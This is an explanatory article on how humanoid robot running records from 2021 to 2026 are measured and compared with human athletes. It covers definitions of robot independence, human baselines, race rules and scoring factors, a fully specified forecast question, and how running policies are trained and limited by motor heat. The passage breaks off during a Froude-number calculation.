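# Robot benchmarks and when an independent robot matches human athletes

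## Robots, benchmarks and human baselines

A humanoid robot is a machine with two legs, a torso and usually two arms, roughly in human proportion. Engineers race them partly because running speed is easy to measure and anyone can understand the result. In April 2026 one ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50:26, against a human world record of 57:20, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). In August another ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026).

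Roboticists disagree about whether an independent robot has matched human athletes, and much of the disagreement comes from how they define the terms. An independent robot does the whole task without human control or help. Xinhua describes the half-marathon winner as running "in autonomous navigation mode", but it hit a barricade, fell and waited for its handlers to set it upright, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). In that article, Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, dismisses the race as a publicity stunt, while Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of Agility Robotics, sees it as an inflection point for worldwide interest in robotics.

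### How a robot moves

Unlike a chatbot, which outputs only text, a robot is an *embodied* system whose outputs move a body through the physical world. The draft robotics vocabulary from ISO (2025), the international standards body, defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with powered joints and some degree of autonomy. It defines autonomy as performing intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. ISO therefore classifies a remotely operated arm as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. Everyday usage is looser, and news reports also call a machine a robot when a person steers it from a distance, which is known as remote control or teleoperation.

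A running robot repeats the same loop many times a second. First, sensors measure the body. On the full-size sprinter in *Push the Limit* (2026), a motion sensor in the torso measures the body's tilt and rate of turn, and encoders in the joints measure each joint's position and speed. A learned program, called the policy, uses these measurements to set a target for every joint. Motor controllers then drive the joints toward these targets until new ones arrive. *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running* (2025) gives the rates for Cassie, a two-legged robot with five powered joints in each leg. Its policy sends targets 40 times a second and its motor controllers run 2,000 times a second, so the controllers make about 50 corrections for each target.

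Engineers commonly train such a policy by reinforcement learning in simulation. The program tries out movements in a physics simulator, receives a reward when the simulated robot does well, and gradually comes to favor whatever movements earned the reward. Engineers then load the trained policy onto the real robot.

This loop does not determine where the robot should go. Cassie's policy received one outside command, a target forward speed. Such commands can come from a person holding a controller or from another program that uses the robot's sensor data. Olkin, Compton and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Chasing Autonomy*, connecting a running policy on a Unitree G1 humanoid to a separate perception and planning system so that the robot could avoid obstacles while running outdoors. A robot can therefore keep its own balance at speed while a person does all the steering, and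 a spectator may not be able to tell that it is being steered.

Handling objects involves the same layers, but the higher ones require more work. In *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) separate planning the task, generating the actions, and converting those actions into position, velocity or torque commands for the joints. Many recent systems combine several of these steps in a vision-language-action model. In *How AI is transforming human robots*, Powrie (2026) explains that such a model translates camera images and a written instruction into physical movement.

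### Benchmarks, milestones and forecast questions

A benchmark is a repeatable test with fixed tasks and a fixed way of scoring. An optician's eye chart is a familiar example. The letters, distance and scoring stay the same, so this year's result can be compared with last year's. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes a robotic example. The company trained its robot model on a list of everyday tasks that Benjie Holson had proposed in a blog post, including turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. On average, the robots succeeded 52 percent of the time and got 72 percent of the way through the tasks. A comparison model without the company's robot pre-training finished none of the tasks and averaged 9 percent progress.

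Benchmarks are mainly useful for comparisons like that one. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the gap in their performance gives some evidence about the effect of the pre-training. But such comparisons only work if the tasks stay fixed. In Holson's version a person hands the key to the robot, while Physical Intelligence had the robot pick it up from a table. If laboratories make a few changes like that, their scores no longer measure the same thing.

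Beating Bolt's time is a milestone, a single event that people take as a sign of progress. It proves that a robot can run that fast, and anyone can understand it, but it gives no failure rate. A race record is also the best result out of many attempts. Xinhua counted 2,056 robots at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, where one robot set the sprint record. The 52 percent in the household test, by contrast, is an average that includes failures.

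Forecast questions work differently, because people have to answer them before the event. Each comes with resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the event has happened. For the question "Will it rain on Saturday?", the criterion might be that the gauge at the airport must show at least a millimetre by midnight. Forecasters answer with probabilities, which are often graded with the Brier score. This is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave rain a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

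Such questions help track progress because they record what people expected before the outcome was known. Their usefulness depends on their wording. For example, the April race would settle a question about whether a humanoid robot would run a half-marathon faster than the human record before 2027. If the question had included the words "without human help", people could dispute the answer, because handlers set the winner back on its feet.

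### Three human baselines

Whether a robot matches humans depends on which humans it is compared with. The human baseline is the human result used for comparison, and in sport there are three obvious candidates: a typical adult, an elite athlete and the world record. A robot that ran the 100 metres in 12 seconds would beat nearly every adult, lose to any Olympic finalist and fall far short of Bolt's world record. A reporter could honestly describe the same run as "faster than humans" or "still slower than humans", depending on the baseline.

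The typical adult is the baseline that takes the most work to establish. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the machine under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. That proposal is for cognitive tests. A running test would need a sample defined differently, because age and fitness affect running much more than schooling does. Researchers often skip this work. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites reviews that found small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. It concludes that "human-level" claims depend on the benchmark and on the people sampled. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for judging AI benchmarks, covers whether a benchmark states human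 performance, how its makers measured it, and whether the people were average or expert.

Elite athletes are the natural baseline in sports where people compete head to head. Table tennis has no record time to beat, so a robot's performance has to be judged by the standing of its opponent. A world record is public and more precise, but it describes one person on one day under the rules of one sport. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* notes that the robots' marks in Beijing are not official replacements for the human ones, because the robots ran under robot-specific categories and conditions.

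The choice of human baseline matters more for some tasks than for others. In distance running, the baselines are far apart, but robots went from the lowest to the highest within a year. The winning robot in the 2025 Beijing half-marathon took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, according to Powrie, a time that many recreational runners beat. The next year's winner was faster than the human world record. For household chores, the baselines are nearly the same. Almost any adult can turn a sock inside out on almost every try, so the typical adult scores close to the maximum, and a robot that succeeds half the time does far worse than almost any adult.

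### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists say in Popa (2026), *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, that running fast on a known course is far easier for a machine than folding clothes. This reflects Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that what is hard for people may be easy for machines, and vice versa. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, pointed to computers that played chess at grandmaster level when someone typed in the moves, at a time when robotics could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces. He explained this by evolution, since animals have had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old.

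Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. He argues that researchers pay attention to tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, or the reverse, and ignore the many that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. The pattern may therefore come from their choice of tasks. A more modest version survives this objection. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, writes that a task's difficulty for humans correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for AI.

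The modest version also fits the races better. Moravec originally counted mobility among the things machines would find hard, but they are now better than people at fast running. Physical Intelligence's view that machines do badly where data are scarce could explain this. A simulator can supply plenty of running practice, while good practice data for handling wet sponges and peanut butter are much harder to get. Either way, how hard a feat is for a person is a poor measure of progress in robotics.

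### Why one result need not carry over

Brooks complains in Scientific American that people mistake a robot's performance at one task for general competence. Onlookers can safely assume that a person who runs a fast half-marathon can also climb stairs, dodge a cyclist and stop at a kerb, but they can't assume this of a robot. The robot sprinters at the Beijing Games supported his point. Several, including the champion, ran into a padded barrier beyond the finish line, AP reported. The clock had already stopped, so braking did not affect the result.

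Part of the reason is the body. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that the fastest half-marathon robots had huge hip and knee motors, small arms, and very light shins and feet, which reduce the energy lost at each footfall. Arms sized only for balance are not much use for lifting boxes. The surroundings matter too, because the half-marathon robots ran on a dedicated course that their teams had rehearsed. Alan Fern of Oregon State University accepts that the unpiloted ones were autonomous for that task, but he calls it "specialized autonomy" and compares it to a car that can follow a lane. He would have found it scientifically interesting to see a robot cross a crowded market it had never been in. Brooks goes further and says that human marathon runners "don't know where the track is". This overstates the contrast, since marathon courses have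 markings and elite runners often follow a lead vehicle.

Failures can also mislead. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) credits the psychologist Chaz Firestone with the point that performance may not reflect underlying competence when people and machines are given a task in different ways. Physical Intelligence's robot could not attempt to hang up an inside-out dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, so this failure is not evidence of how capable its policy is.

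Training methods transfer between robots better than results do. *Push the Limit* applied the same training framework to a second, smaller humanoid, 1.36 metres tall, which ran 100 metres in 22 seconds, more than twice Bolt's time. Cassie ran five kilometres outdoors in 2021 using a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and Hurst says teams around the world now reproduce that approach at a fraction of the cost. A record is decent evidence about motors, cooling and training methods, but much weaker evidence about what the same robot could do in a kitchen.

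### The kinds of evidence

Laboratory results come with the fullest description of the robot and the conditions, but the robot's builders usually take the measurements. The *Push the Limit* team marked out 100 metres with a tape measure and took the time from video frames, which it published so that others could check. Public races add rivals and witnesses, but a finishing time does not show whether the robot or a person was steering. Matches against people demand more of a robot's perception because opponents do unexpected things. In *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*, Randolph describes a robot that played tennis against a person and anticipated unpredictable moves, and cites it as a sign that robots are catching up with human athletes.

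Object-handling tests come closest to the work people want robots to do. Hurst told AP that true progress will show in warehouses and factories where humanoids work autonomously for hours. Forecasting records show how well researchers and forecasters predicted these results, and so how much weight their next predictions deserve.

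## What makes a robot independent and what counts as matching an athlete

Nobody steered the robot that won Beijing's 2026 half-marathon, but it had a rehearsed course and, reportedly, handlers to pick it up. Whether it was independent depends on whether the word rules out help as well as steering. "Independent" can cover at least eight conditions, and two people watching the same race can disagree because they require different ones.

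### Eight conditions inside "independent"

People usually call a robot independent if nobody steers it. The rule book of the first World Humanoid Robot Games, 2025世界人形机器人运动会组委会's *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则* (2025), required a fully autonomous robot to complete the whole event by itself, apart from a start command that an operator sent from a marked area. Each team chose between remote control and full autonomy before the race and could not switch afterwards. Semi-autonomous robots counted as remote-controlled. A looser rule would count a robot as autonomous if it ran the straights alone but a person steered it around every bend.

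A robot can operate without human control and still perceive nothing beyond its own body. The Games required full autonomy in gymnastics and dancing, where a robot can replay a rehearsed routine without a camera while its policy keeps it upright. A forecaster who wants the robot to see where it is going therefore has to require onboard sensing and computing. Otherwise, beacons beside the track could guide the robot, or a distant server could process its images, and it might be unable to find its way anywhere else. The organisers partly ruled this out by banning markers in the venue and requiring each robot to be one self-contained machine. But they exempted routers and told teams to bring their own networks, which can carry images to a server, and the definition of full autonomy does not specify where the computing happens.

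Onboard power is easier to check. At the Games, robots had to carry their own energy source, and teams could not change batteries during the 100, 400 or 1,500 metres. A rule that permits battery changes favors light robots with small batteries. Tiangong Ultra, which won the 2025 half-marathon, had its battery changed three times, according to 环球网's *人形机器人挑战“半马” 冠军靠什么赢得比赛?* (2025). Each battery therefore had to last an average of about 5.3 kilometres, a quarter of the distance.

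A map or a rehearsal lets engineers work out in advance what the robot would otherwise have to work out while running, such as where the bends are and how fast to take them. If the map is precise enough, the robot mostly has to keep track of its own position. Organisers have allowed both. At the Games, robots had time to map the venue before the factory events. For the 2026 half-marathon, each team had a "butler" whose services included mapping the course, according to Beijing Municipal Government (2025). Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* describes how teams also ran the full distance at night, under race procedure, shortly before the race.

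Handlers can do anything from carrying a spare battery to holding the robot up. In the 2025 half-marathon, some trainers physically supported their robots, according to Xinhua's *UBTECH-backed robot triumphs in historic half-marathon*. A finishing time achieved with that support doesn't show that the robot can balance on its own for 21 kilometres.

Recovery from falls should have its own rule, because a robot can run without handlers until it trips. Under the Games rule book, an operator could ask the referee for permission to enter the track and set a fallen robot upright while the clock kept running. This applied to fully autonomous robots too, so a robot could record an official "fully autonomous" time even if a person had lifted it off the floor during the run. A stricter organiser could allow falls but require the robot to get up unaided, which would exclude robots that work only with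 staff close by.

Comparing a robot with a human runner is meaningful only if the rules limit the robot's body, since wheeled machines outran people long ago. The Games required robots in the track events to have a torso, arms and two feet. The distance from a robot's centre of gravity to its soles also had to be between 40 and 70 percent of its height, which rules out a small body on stilts. The organisers explicitly banned springs and other launch aids only in the two jumping events. The humanoid leagues of RoboCup, the robot soccer competition, restrict sensors as well as bodies.

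The last condition is that the same robot can also do other tasks, just as one decathlete must compete in all ten events. Teams at the Games could enter a different robot in each event, and the factory, hospital and hotel events allowed robots with wheeled bases. A team could therefore do well in sprinting and in sorting medicine boxes without having one robot that could do both.

An agreed scale of autonomy would make some of this work unnecessary. In February 2026 China's industry ministry unveiled a standard system for humanoid robots, drafted by more than 120 research institutions and manufacturers, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026). The roadmap for the system aims for international adoption through ISO and the electrical standards body IEC by 2028. The race organisers have used much coarser categories, with only two or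 three kinds of control. Even a finer scale would need a description of the task alongside it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5, but a buyer can learn little from a car's grade without knowing the roads, speeds and weather in which the system works.

### What "matches human athletes" can mean

Besides the typical adult, the elite athlete and the world record, the people who run a race alongside the robots are another human baseline. They face the same hills and weather. In Beijing in April 2026, the fastest man finished in 1:07:47 and the fastest woman in 1:18:06, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). Zhou (2026) reports in *Letter from China* that one Tien Kung Ultra robot finished in an hour and a quarter. It was faster than every woman in the race but slower than the men's winner,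 and about 18 minutes slower than the world record of 57:20.

The number of runs matters as much as the baseline. Suppose 100 robots enter a race and each independently has a 5 percent chance of beating the human record. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 percent, even though each robot has a 95 percent chance of failing. Human records are also the best of many attempts, so comparing a robot record with a human one is fair, but a single robot record doesn't show that robots *reliably* outrun people. The April race offers somewhat better evidence than a single run because all three robots on the podium beat the human record, as The Next Web reports. However, all three were the same model, and *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (Tao, Chen and Niu, 2026) reports that only 47 of the 102 teams finished.

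Robots may also compete under more lenient rules than humans. A false start disqualifies a human sprinter, but robots at the 2025 Games received only a two-second penalty, and they had three minutes to complete the 100 metres. These concessions make an event easier to finish but don't make robots faster, so they hardly affect a comparison of speeds.

The scoring is more likely to mislead. To reward autonomy, the organisers of the 2025 Games multiplied the times of fully autonomous robots by 0.8. A robot that ran 100 metres in 11.9 seconds would have had an official result of 9.52, just under Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. The organisers made the 100 metres a fully autonomous event for 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government (2026), so that race no longer needs the adjustment. A forecast question should still use the measured time.

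"Matches" can also refer to what engineers could do, whether or not they have done it. In surveys, AI researchers estimate when it will be feasible for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest humans over 5 kilometres, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year if it chose to. These forecasts are hard to score because that date can pass without anyone holding a race.

### How the half-marathon organisers chose

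The organisers of the Beijing half-marathon have made these choices twice. In 2025 they required robots to look human and to walk or run on two legs, and they banned wheels, according to *全球首个人形机器人半程马拉松北京亦庄开跑* (王, 2025). Beijing Municipal Government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled* (2025) explains that a robot could run autonomously, follow along or obey an engineer's remote control, and that a team could send in a backup robot. The final time was the running time plus penalties, regardless of how the robot was controlled.

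The organisers tightened the rules after that race went badly, with some robots needing human assistance or a substitute. Yang (2025), in *Stricter race rules planned for second robot half-marathon*, quotes the local official Liang Liang as saying that autonomy was "no longer optional". That was an exaggeration, because remote-controlled robots could still enter, although they were now penalised.

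| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Autonomous, following along or remote | Autonomous or remote, in a single ranking |
| Final time | Running time plus penalties | Autonomous: running time plus penalties. Remote: running time × 1.2, plus penalties |
| Battery changes | Clock keeps running, no further penalty | Stricter penalties for changes on the track |
| Replacement robots | Penalty of 10 minutes or more | Stricter penalties |
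| People on the course | Trainers alongside the robots | Operators in vehicles unless absolutely necessary, nobody following on foot |
| Time limit | 4 hours 10 minutes | 3 hours 40 minutes |

The 2025 scoring and time limit come from 环球网. For 2026, 孙's *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑* gives the formula, which was still provisional at the time, and the ban on followers, while the Belt and Road Portal gives the time limit. Rules can change late. Two days before the 2025 race, CGTN's *New rules defined for world's 1st humanoid robot half-marathon* (2025) reported a limit of three and a half hours and a time penalty for changing batteries away from a supply station, neither of which matches the final rules. If a forecast question says only "under the rules of the race", the organisers can therefore change what it means.

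The factor of 1.2 decided the 2026 result. A remote-controlled robot from the phone maker Honor covered the course in 48:19, which the factor raised to about 57:59. An autonomous Honor robot of the same type won in 50:26. To beat it, the remote-controlled robot would have needed an unadjusted time under about 42:02. The adjusted time is slower than the human record, although the robot actually ran the course nine minutes faster than the record. Adjusted times are therefore useful only for ranking robots against each other, not for comparing them with people.

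The factor also doesn't measure how much a human operator helps. Liang told the Belt and Road Portal that it was meant to encourage research on autonomous navigation. The two Honor robots give a rough idea of how much an operator helps, since the autonomous one took only 4 percent longer than the remote-controlled one. Each ran only once, and the remote-controlled robot may have lost time in a fall, so the true gap could be larger. Still, the result suggests that either the autonomous navigation was very good or a human pilot can add little on a mapped course.

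A judge in a golf cart accompanied each robot and recorded violations, battery swaps and penalties as they happened, while chips and pressure-sensitive mats recorded the times, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). 李 (2026) reports in *从能跑能跳到能干活,2026机器人半马释放产业升级信号* that humans could intervene for autonomous teams in only four situations, but does not list them.

Press accounts are a poor substitute for the judges' logs. Smithsonian magazine, The Next Web and Scientific American all report that the autonomous winner fell and needed help, but ARA (2026) reports that the remote-controlled robot fell, 100 metres from the finish. Both may have fallen, or someone may have confused the two, which were the same model. If only the remote-controlled robot fell, the winner might meet a rule against human help.

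### Brooks and Fern on the April race

Alan Fern's "specialized autonomy" and Rodney Brooks's warning about general competence are both based on the fact that the robots ran a course mapped in advance. Brooks told Scientific American that the race did not demonstrate safety, interaction with real people or an ability to interact with the world, "because it's all premapped". He also asked how many support people and vehicles each robot had. A robot that ran safely in a crowd would impress him.

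The evidence supports much of Brooks's view. The organisers offered the maps and the rehearsal, and they put barriers or landscaped strips between the robots and the human runners. Zhou describes an Honor robot that could not stop in time and hit the safety barrier. A machine as tall as a person that travels at 25 kilometres an hour and cannot reliably stop would be unsafe in a crowd. The small gap between the piloted and unpiloted Honor robots also fits Brooks's view, because a course that demanded little judgment would be expected to produce a small gap.

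Brooks goes too far, though, in saying that the robots had no ability to interact with the world. The course had 22 turns, slopes of up to 8 percent and more than ten types of terrain, so even a robot with a perfect map had to keep correcting its footing and position. Zhou also saw a Tien Kung Ultra swerve past a rival in the last 50 metres. If that robot was steering itself, it was reacting to the rival's position, which no map could have shown in advance.

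Fern's comparison with lane-following cars matches how engineers use the word "autonomous", which is honest as long as they state the task. But the comparison makes the robots seem more autonomous than they are. A lane-following car can handle marked roads it has never seen, whereas the Beijing teams had prepared for one particular road. Until such a robot runs a fast half-marathon on an unfamiliar course, its autonomy is narrower than lane following. Fern's definition also sets no limit on how narrow the task can be, so even a dancing robot that replays a stored routine counts as autonomous.

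Near the finish line, a robotic guide dog from the mapping company Amap led a visually impaired man through narrow passages and a dense crowd and found a supply station without a preset route, according to 李. This was close to the crowded market that Fern had in mind. The robot has four legs and was not one of the racers, and the account relies heavily on the company. It still suggests that robots can navigate among strangers at walking pace, but have yet to do so on two legs at record speed.

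Jonathan Hurst, who built Cassie with Fern, thinks critics expect too much, and compares them to people who complained that the first cars didn't fly. He has a point about the engineering, but his own company, Agility Robotics, has spent much of the past two years getting its humanoid to operate safely in a warehouse, which supports Brooks's view that much work remains after a robot can walk and run. Fern's usage is more practical for judging forecasts, provided that the question states the task in full. Brooks's warning applies to readers who forget the task's conditions when they interpret the answer.

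### A forecast question with every condition written out

The following question takes a position on each of the conditions above, including those it waives.

*Will an independent humanoid robot run a half-marathon faster than the human world record in 2027?* The answer is yes only if a single robot meets all of these clauses in one race:

1. The race starts between 1 January and 31 December 2027, covers at least 21.0975 kilometres and is open to teams from more than one organisation.
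2. The robot has a torso, two arms and two legs, stands between 1.2 and 2 metres tall, and touches the ground only with its feet except during a fall. It has no wheels. Springs in the legs or feet are acceptable.
3. From the start signal to the finish, no person sends the robot any command. An emergency stop ends the attempt.
4. The robot carries all its energy from the start. Nobody changes or charges its batteries, and no other robot replaces it.
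5. All sensing and computing take place on the robot. It may receive satellite positioning signals, but no other data, and it may not use beacons or markers that anyone has placed for robots.
6. The organisers reveal the route to the teams no more than 24 hours before the start. No team maps it or runs on it before the race, and nobody loads a detailed map of it into the robot.
7. Nobody touches the robot or clears its path during the race. Barriers that stand along the whole course are acceptable.
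8. The robot may fall if it gets up without help. The clock keeps running.
9. The robot does not have to perform any other task.
10. The human baseline is the men's world record on the morning of the race. It was 57:20 in April 2026.
11. The robot's time is the unadjusted time between the start and finish lines, without any factor for its method of control.
12. One run is enough, but it must actually take place. A demonstration over a shorter distance, a simulation or a company's statement that it could do it does not count.
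13. The organisers publish the time and a judge's log that covers clauses 3 to 8 within 60 days. If they do not, the answer is no.

The April 2026 winner would have failed clause 6, and clause 7 as well if the reports of its fall are right. The next Beijing race is on 18 April 2027, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration*. If the organisers again provide maps and rehearsals, no robot in that race can resolve the question as yes, however fast it runs. Without clause 6, the question would be about Fern's specialised autonomy, and a yes would be far more likely, since the 2026 winner had almost seven minutes to spare. Someone with Brooks's concerns could keep clause 6 and also require the robot to stop for a dummy that staff push onto the course. A yes would then be much less likely than under either of the other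 versions.

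## How running robots work and how their running is measured

To run fast, a robot needs a control policy that keeps it upright and a body that doesn't overheat. Engineers can now train the policy in hours, so the body is often the limiting factor.

### Training a running policy

Engineers first simulate thousands of copies of the robot at once, each with the same masses, joints and motor limits as the real one. For the 1.8-metre sprinter in *Push the Limit*, eight graphics cards simulated 32,768 copies, and training took about 15 hours. Each copy receives a command, such as a forward speed of 5 metres per second (m/s). The policy, which is the program being trained, picks a target angle for each of the robot's 17 joints 50 times a second.

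At first the copies mostly fall over. The simulator scores every step with a reward, which is a weighted sum of many terms. The main one usually rewards running at the commanded speed. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPRINT*, define it as

r = w · exp(−(v_command − v)² / σ)

where v is the robot's actual speed. The term equals w when the two speeds match and shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks. After each batch of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the policy slightly to earn more reward.

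A policy rewarded only for speed might learn a gait that wrecks the robot. *Push the Limit* therefore gives a weight of 5 to matching the commanded speed, and −5 each to placing the feet less than 20 centimetres apart and pushing a joint past its limits. Smaller penalties cover sliding feet, jerky movements and energy use. Wei and colleagues also penalise having both feet in the air below 1.5 m/s and both on the ground above 3 m/s, which encourages the policy to walk at low speeds and run at high ones.

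A badly chosen reward term can prevent the behaviour it is meant to produce. Engineers usually teach turning by rewarding the robot for rotating at the commanded rate. But a sprinter's torso twists back and forth with every stride, so this reward penalises the twisting that fast running requires. *Push the Limit* rewarded the direction of travel instead. In simulation at 6.5 m/s, the robot's turning radius fell from 147 metres to 24.

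Many teams add a reward for moving like a person. Wei and colleagues based this reward on only 14 seconds of human walking, jogging and running. When they removed it, the robot's top speed in simulation rose slightly, from 5.96 to 6.06 m/s, but its movements became unnatural. Gradually raising the commanded speed during training had a much larger effect on top speed. Without it, the robot reached only 4.48 m/s.

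A simulator never matches reality exactly, so engineers vary its physics at random. The simulated robots in *Push the Limit* differed in mass by up to 5 kilograms either way, their motors responded up to 20 milliseconds late, and every 5 to 10 seconds a shove changed their speed by up to 1 m/s. A policy that works across all these variations is more likely to work on the real robot, which is like one more variation. The team then loaded the policy onto the robot without further training. Wei and colleagues did the same with a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid about as tall as a child. When commanded to run at 6 m/s, it reached 5.96 m/s in simulation and 5.91 m/s in reality.

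### Cassie and its successors

Transfer from simulation used to work less well. Cassie, the robot on which Oregon State University developed much of this approach, is little more than a pair of legs. It is about a metre tall, weighs 31 kilograms and has leaf springs in its legs, according to *Feedback Control of a Cassie Bipedal Robot* (2018). In 2021 it covered 5 kilometres outdoors in 53 minutes and 3 seconds on one battery charge. Oregon State University's *Cassie the robot* describes it as the first two-legged robot to use machine learning to control a running gait outdoors. The time included about six and a half minutes of resets after two falls, one caused by an overheated computer and the other by turning too fast. Without the resets, Cassie averaged about 1.8 m/s, a slow jog.

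The team then used a search in simulation to make Cassie faster. The search favoured long, infrequent strides, much like those of human runners, rather than the quicker steps the team had expected to help, according to *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running*. Cassie couldn't stand still using its running policy, so the team had to switch to a second policy after the finish. Switching at an arbitrary moment worked less than 10 percent of the time. When the team instead waited until one foot was at its highest point and commanded a slight backward speed, the switch worked every time in more than 20 trials.

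On 11 May 2022, Cassie set the first record for 100 metres by a two-legged robot. Guinness World Records' *Fastest 100 m by a bipedal robot* gives the time as 24.73 seconds, while the team's paper gives 24.37, so someone may have swapped two digits. In simulation, Cassie could run at 5 m/s with the same controller and finish in about 22 seconds, but the real robot could not. Cassie was not independent, because it had no camera and an operator corrected its heading.

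In August 2026, a team from the Japanese company GMO entered a Unitree G1 in the World Humanoid Robot Games. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot ran 100 metres in 24.3 seconds while steering itself by camera. The team added a camera, a computer and heat-conducting metal plates, but did not build a special racing body. The time would have beaten the world record for two-legged robots four years earlier, but in 2026 it earned 13th place out of 74.

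| Year | Robot | Distance | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cassie | 5 km | 53:03 | 1.6 m/s |
| 2022 | Cassie | 100 m | 24.73 s | 4.0 m/s |
| 2026 | Unitree G1, lightly modified | 100 m | 24.3 s | 4.1 m/s |
| 2026 | *Push the Limit* sprinter | 100 m | 14 s | 7.1 m/s |
| 2026 | Honor's half-marathon winner | 21.1 km | 50:26 | 7.0 m/s |
| 2026 | Record sprinter at the Beijing Games | 100 m | 8.64 s | 11.6 m/s |

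The Honor robot ran a half-marathon at about the same speed as the *Push the Limit* robot ran 100 metres. Alan Fern of Oregon State told Scientific American that the progress in the half-marathon came from "good old-fashioned engineering and investment" rather than a scientific advance. The training recipes are refinements of the one Cassie used, which supports Fern's view.

### The body of a fast robot

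A running leg has to push hard against the ground and then swing forward quickly. The push requires high torque, the turning force at a joint, so fast robots have large hip and knee motors. The swing is easier if the shin and foot are light, because weight matters more the further it is from the hip. A kilogram at the ankle, 0.9 metres from the hip, takes nine times as much torque to swing as a kilogram 0.3 metres from the hip. The arms need only enough mass to counterbalance the legs. The *Push the Limit* team cut its robot from 70 kilograms to 60 for its timed sprint.

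A higher gear ratio reduces the heat a motor produces during the push by multiplying its torque, but it also makes the leg slower to accelerate during the swing because the motor must spin faster. De (2026), in *The Secret to Marathon-Winning Humanoid Robots*, estimates that the best ratio is about 45:1 for running at 7 m/s and 30:1 for walking at 1.5 m/s. At 7 m/s, the knee motor would give off about 150 watts of heat with the running ratio and more than 300 watts with the walking ratio. These figures are rough because Honor has not published its motor specifications, so De used a catalogue motor of similar size. The difference in heat may help explain why general-purpose humanoids did badly in the half-marathon, where Unitree reportedly tried to cool its robot with a backpack of ice.

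Heat limits long runs because it builds up. A motor's heat output grows with the square of its torque, and the heat escapes slowly from a compact leg. At first, the motors in the GMO team's G1 shut down after about 50 metres and the robot fell. The team then penalised torque during training, added the heat-conducting plates and wrote software that slowed the robot when its motor electronics reached 120 °C. The robot went on to run the 1,500 metres in 7:43.89, during which the temperature rose from 53 °C to 119 °C. Honor pumped liquid through its robot's four leg motors, each with a separate circuit. De calls this cooling a key factor in the half-marathon pace, because air alone could not continuously remove 150 watts of heat from a knee.

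Better training can replace some of this hardware. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged Unitree Go2 carrying 5 kilograms at 1 m/s. With an ordinary policy, the robot overheated after 19 minutes. The team trained a new policy by calculating the temperature that each motor would eventually reach with the current gait and penalising the hottest ones. They used eventual temperatures because a simulated attempt lasts seconds, while motors take tens of minutes to heat up. An extra 10 watts of heat warms a motor by only half a degree in 20 seconds, but eventually by about 20 degrees. The new policy walked on straighter legs and kept going for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out. Nobody has shown a gain of this size in a running humanoid, which has only two legs to share the load.

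Hardware still limits how fast robots can run. At top speed, the hips and knees of the *Push the Limit* robot reached about 99 percent of their torque limits, and when the team relaxed those limits in simulation, the robot ran faster. Inami and colleagues likewise report that heat determined their robot's pace in every event. Yanran Ding of the University of Michigan, however, told Scientific American that "the limit is no longer the hardware" and that engineers can now concentrate on algorithms. That may be true of navigation and household work.

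### Speed, Froude number and cost of transport

Speed is the simplest measure of running, but papers report different kinds of speed. The GMO robot's software commanded 4.0 m/s for almost all of the 1,500 metres. Its sensors recorded an average of 2.98 m/s, while the official time gives an average of 3.23 m/s. Speed calculated from a time over a measured distance is the most reliable of the three, and peak or commanded speeds aren't comparable with it.

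Longer legs make a given speed easier, so researchers who compare bodies of different sizes often use the Froude number:

Fr = v² / (gL)

Here v is speed, L is leg length and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². When someone walks, the body moves in an arc over the planted foot, and staying on that arc requires an acceleration of v²/L towards the foot. The Froude number is this acceleration divided by g. Above 1, gravity is too weak to keep a stiff-legged walker on the ground, but people usually start running at about 0.5.

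Honor's half-marathon winner averaged 6.97 m/s. An Honor engineer told PBS that its legs were about 95 centimetres long, which gives

Fr = 6.97² / (9.81 × 0.95) ≈ 5.2

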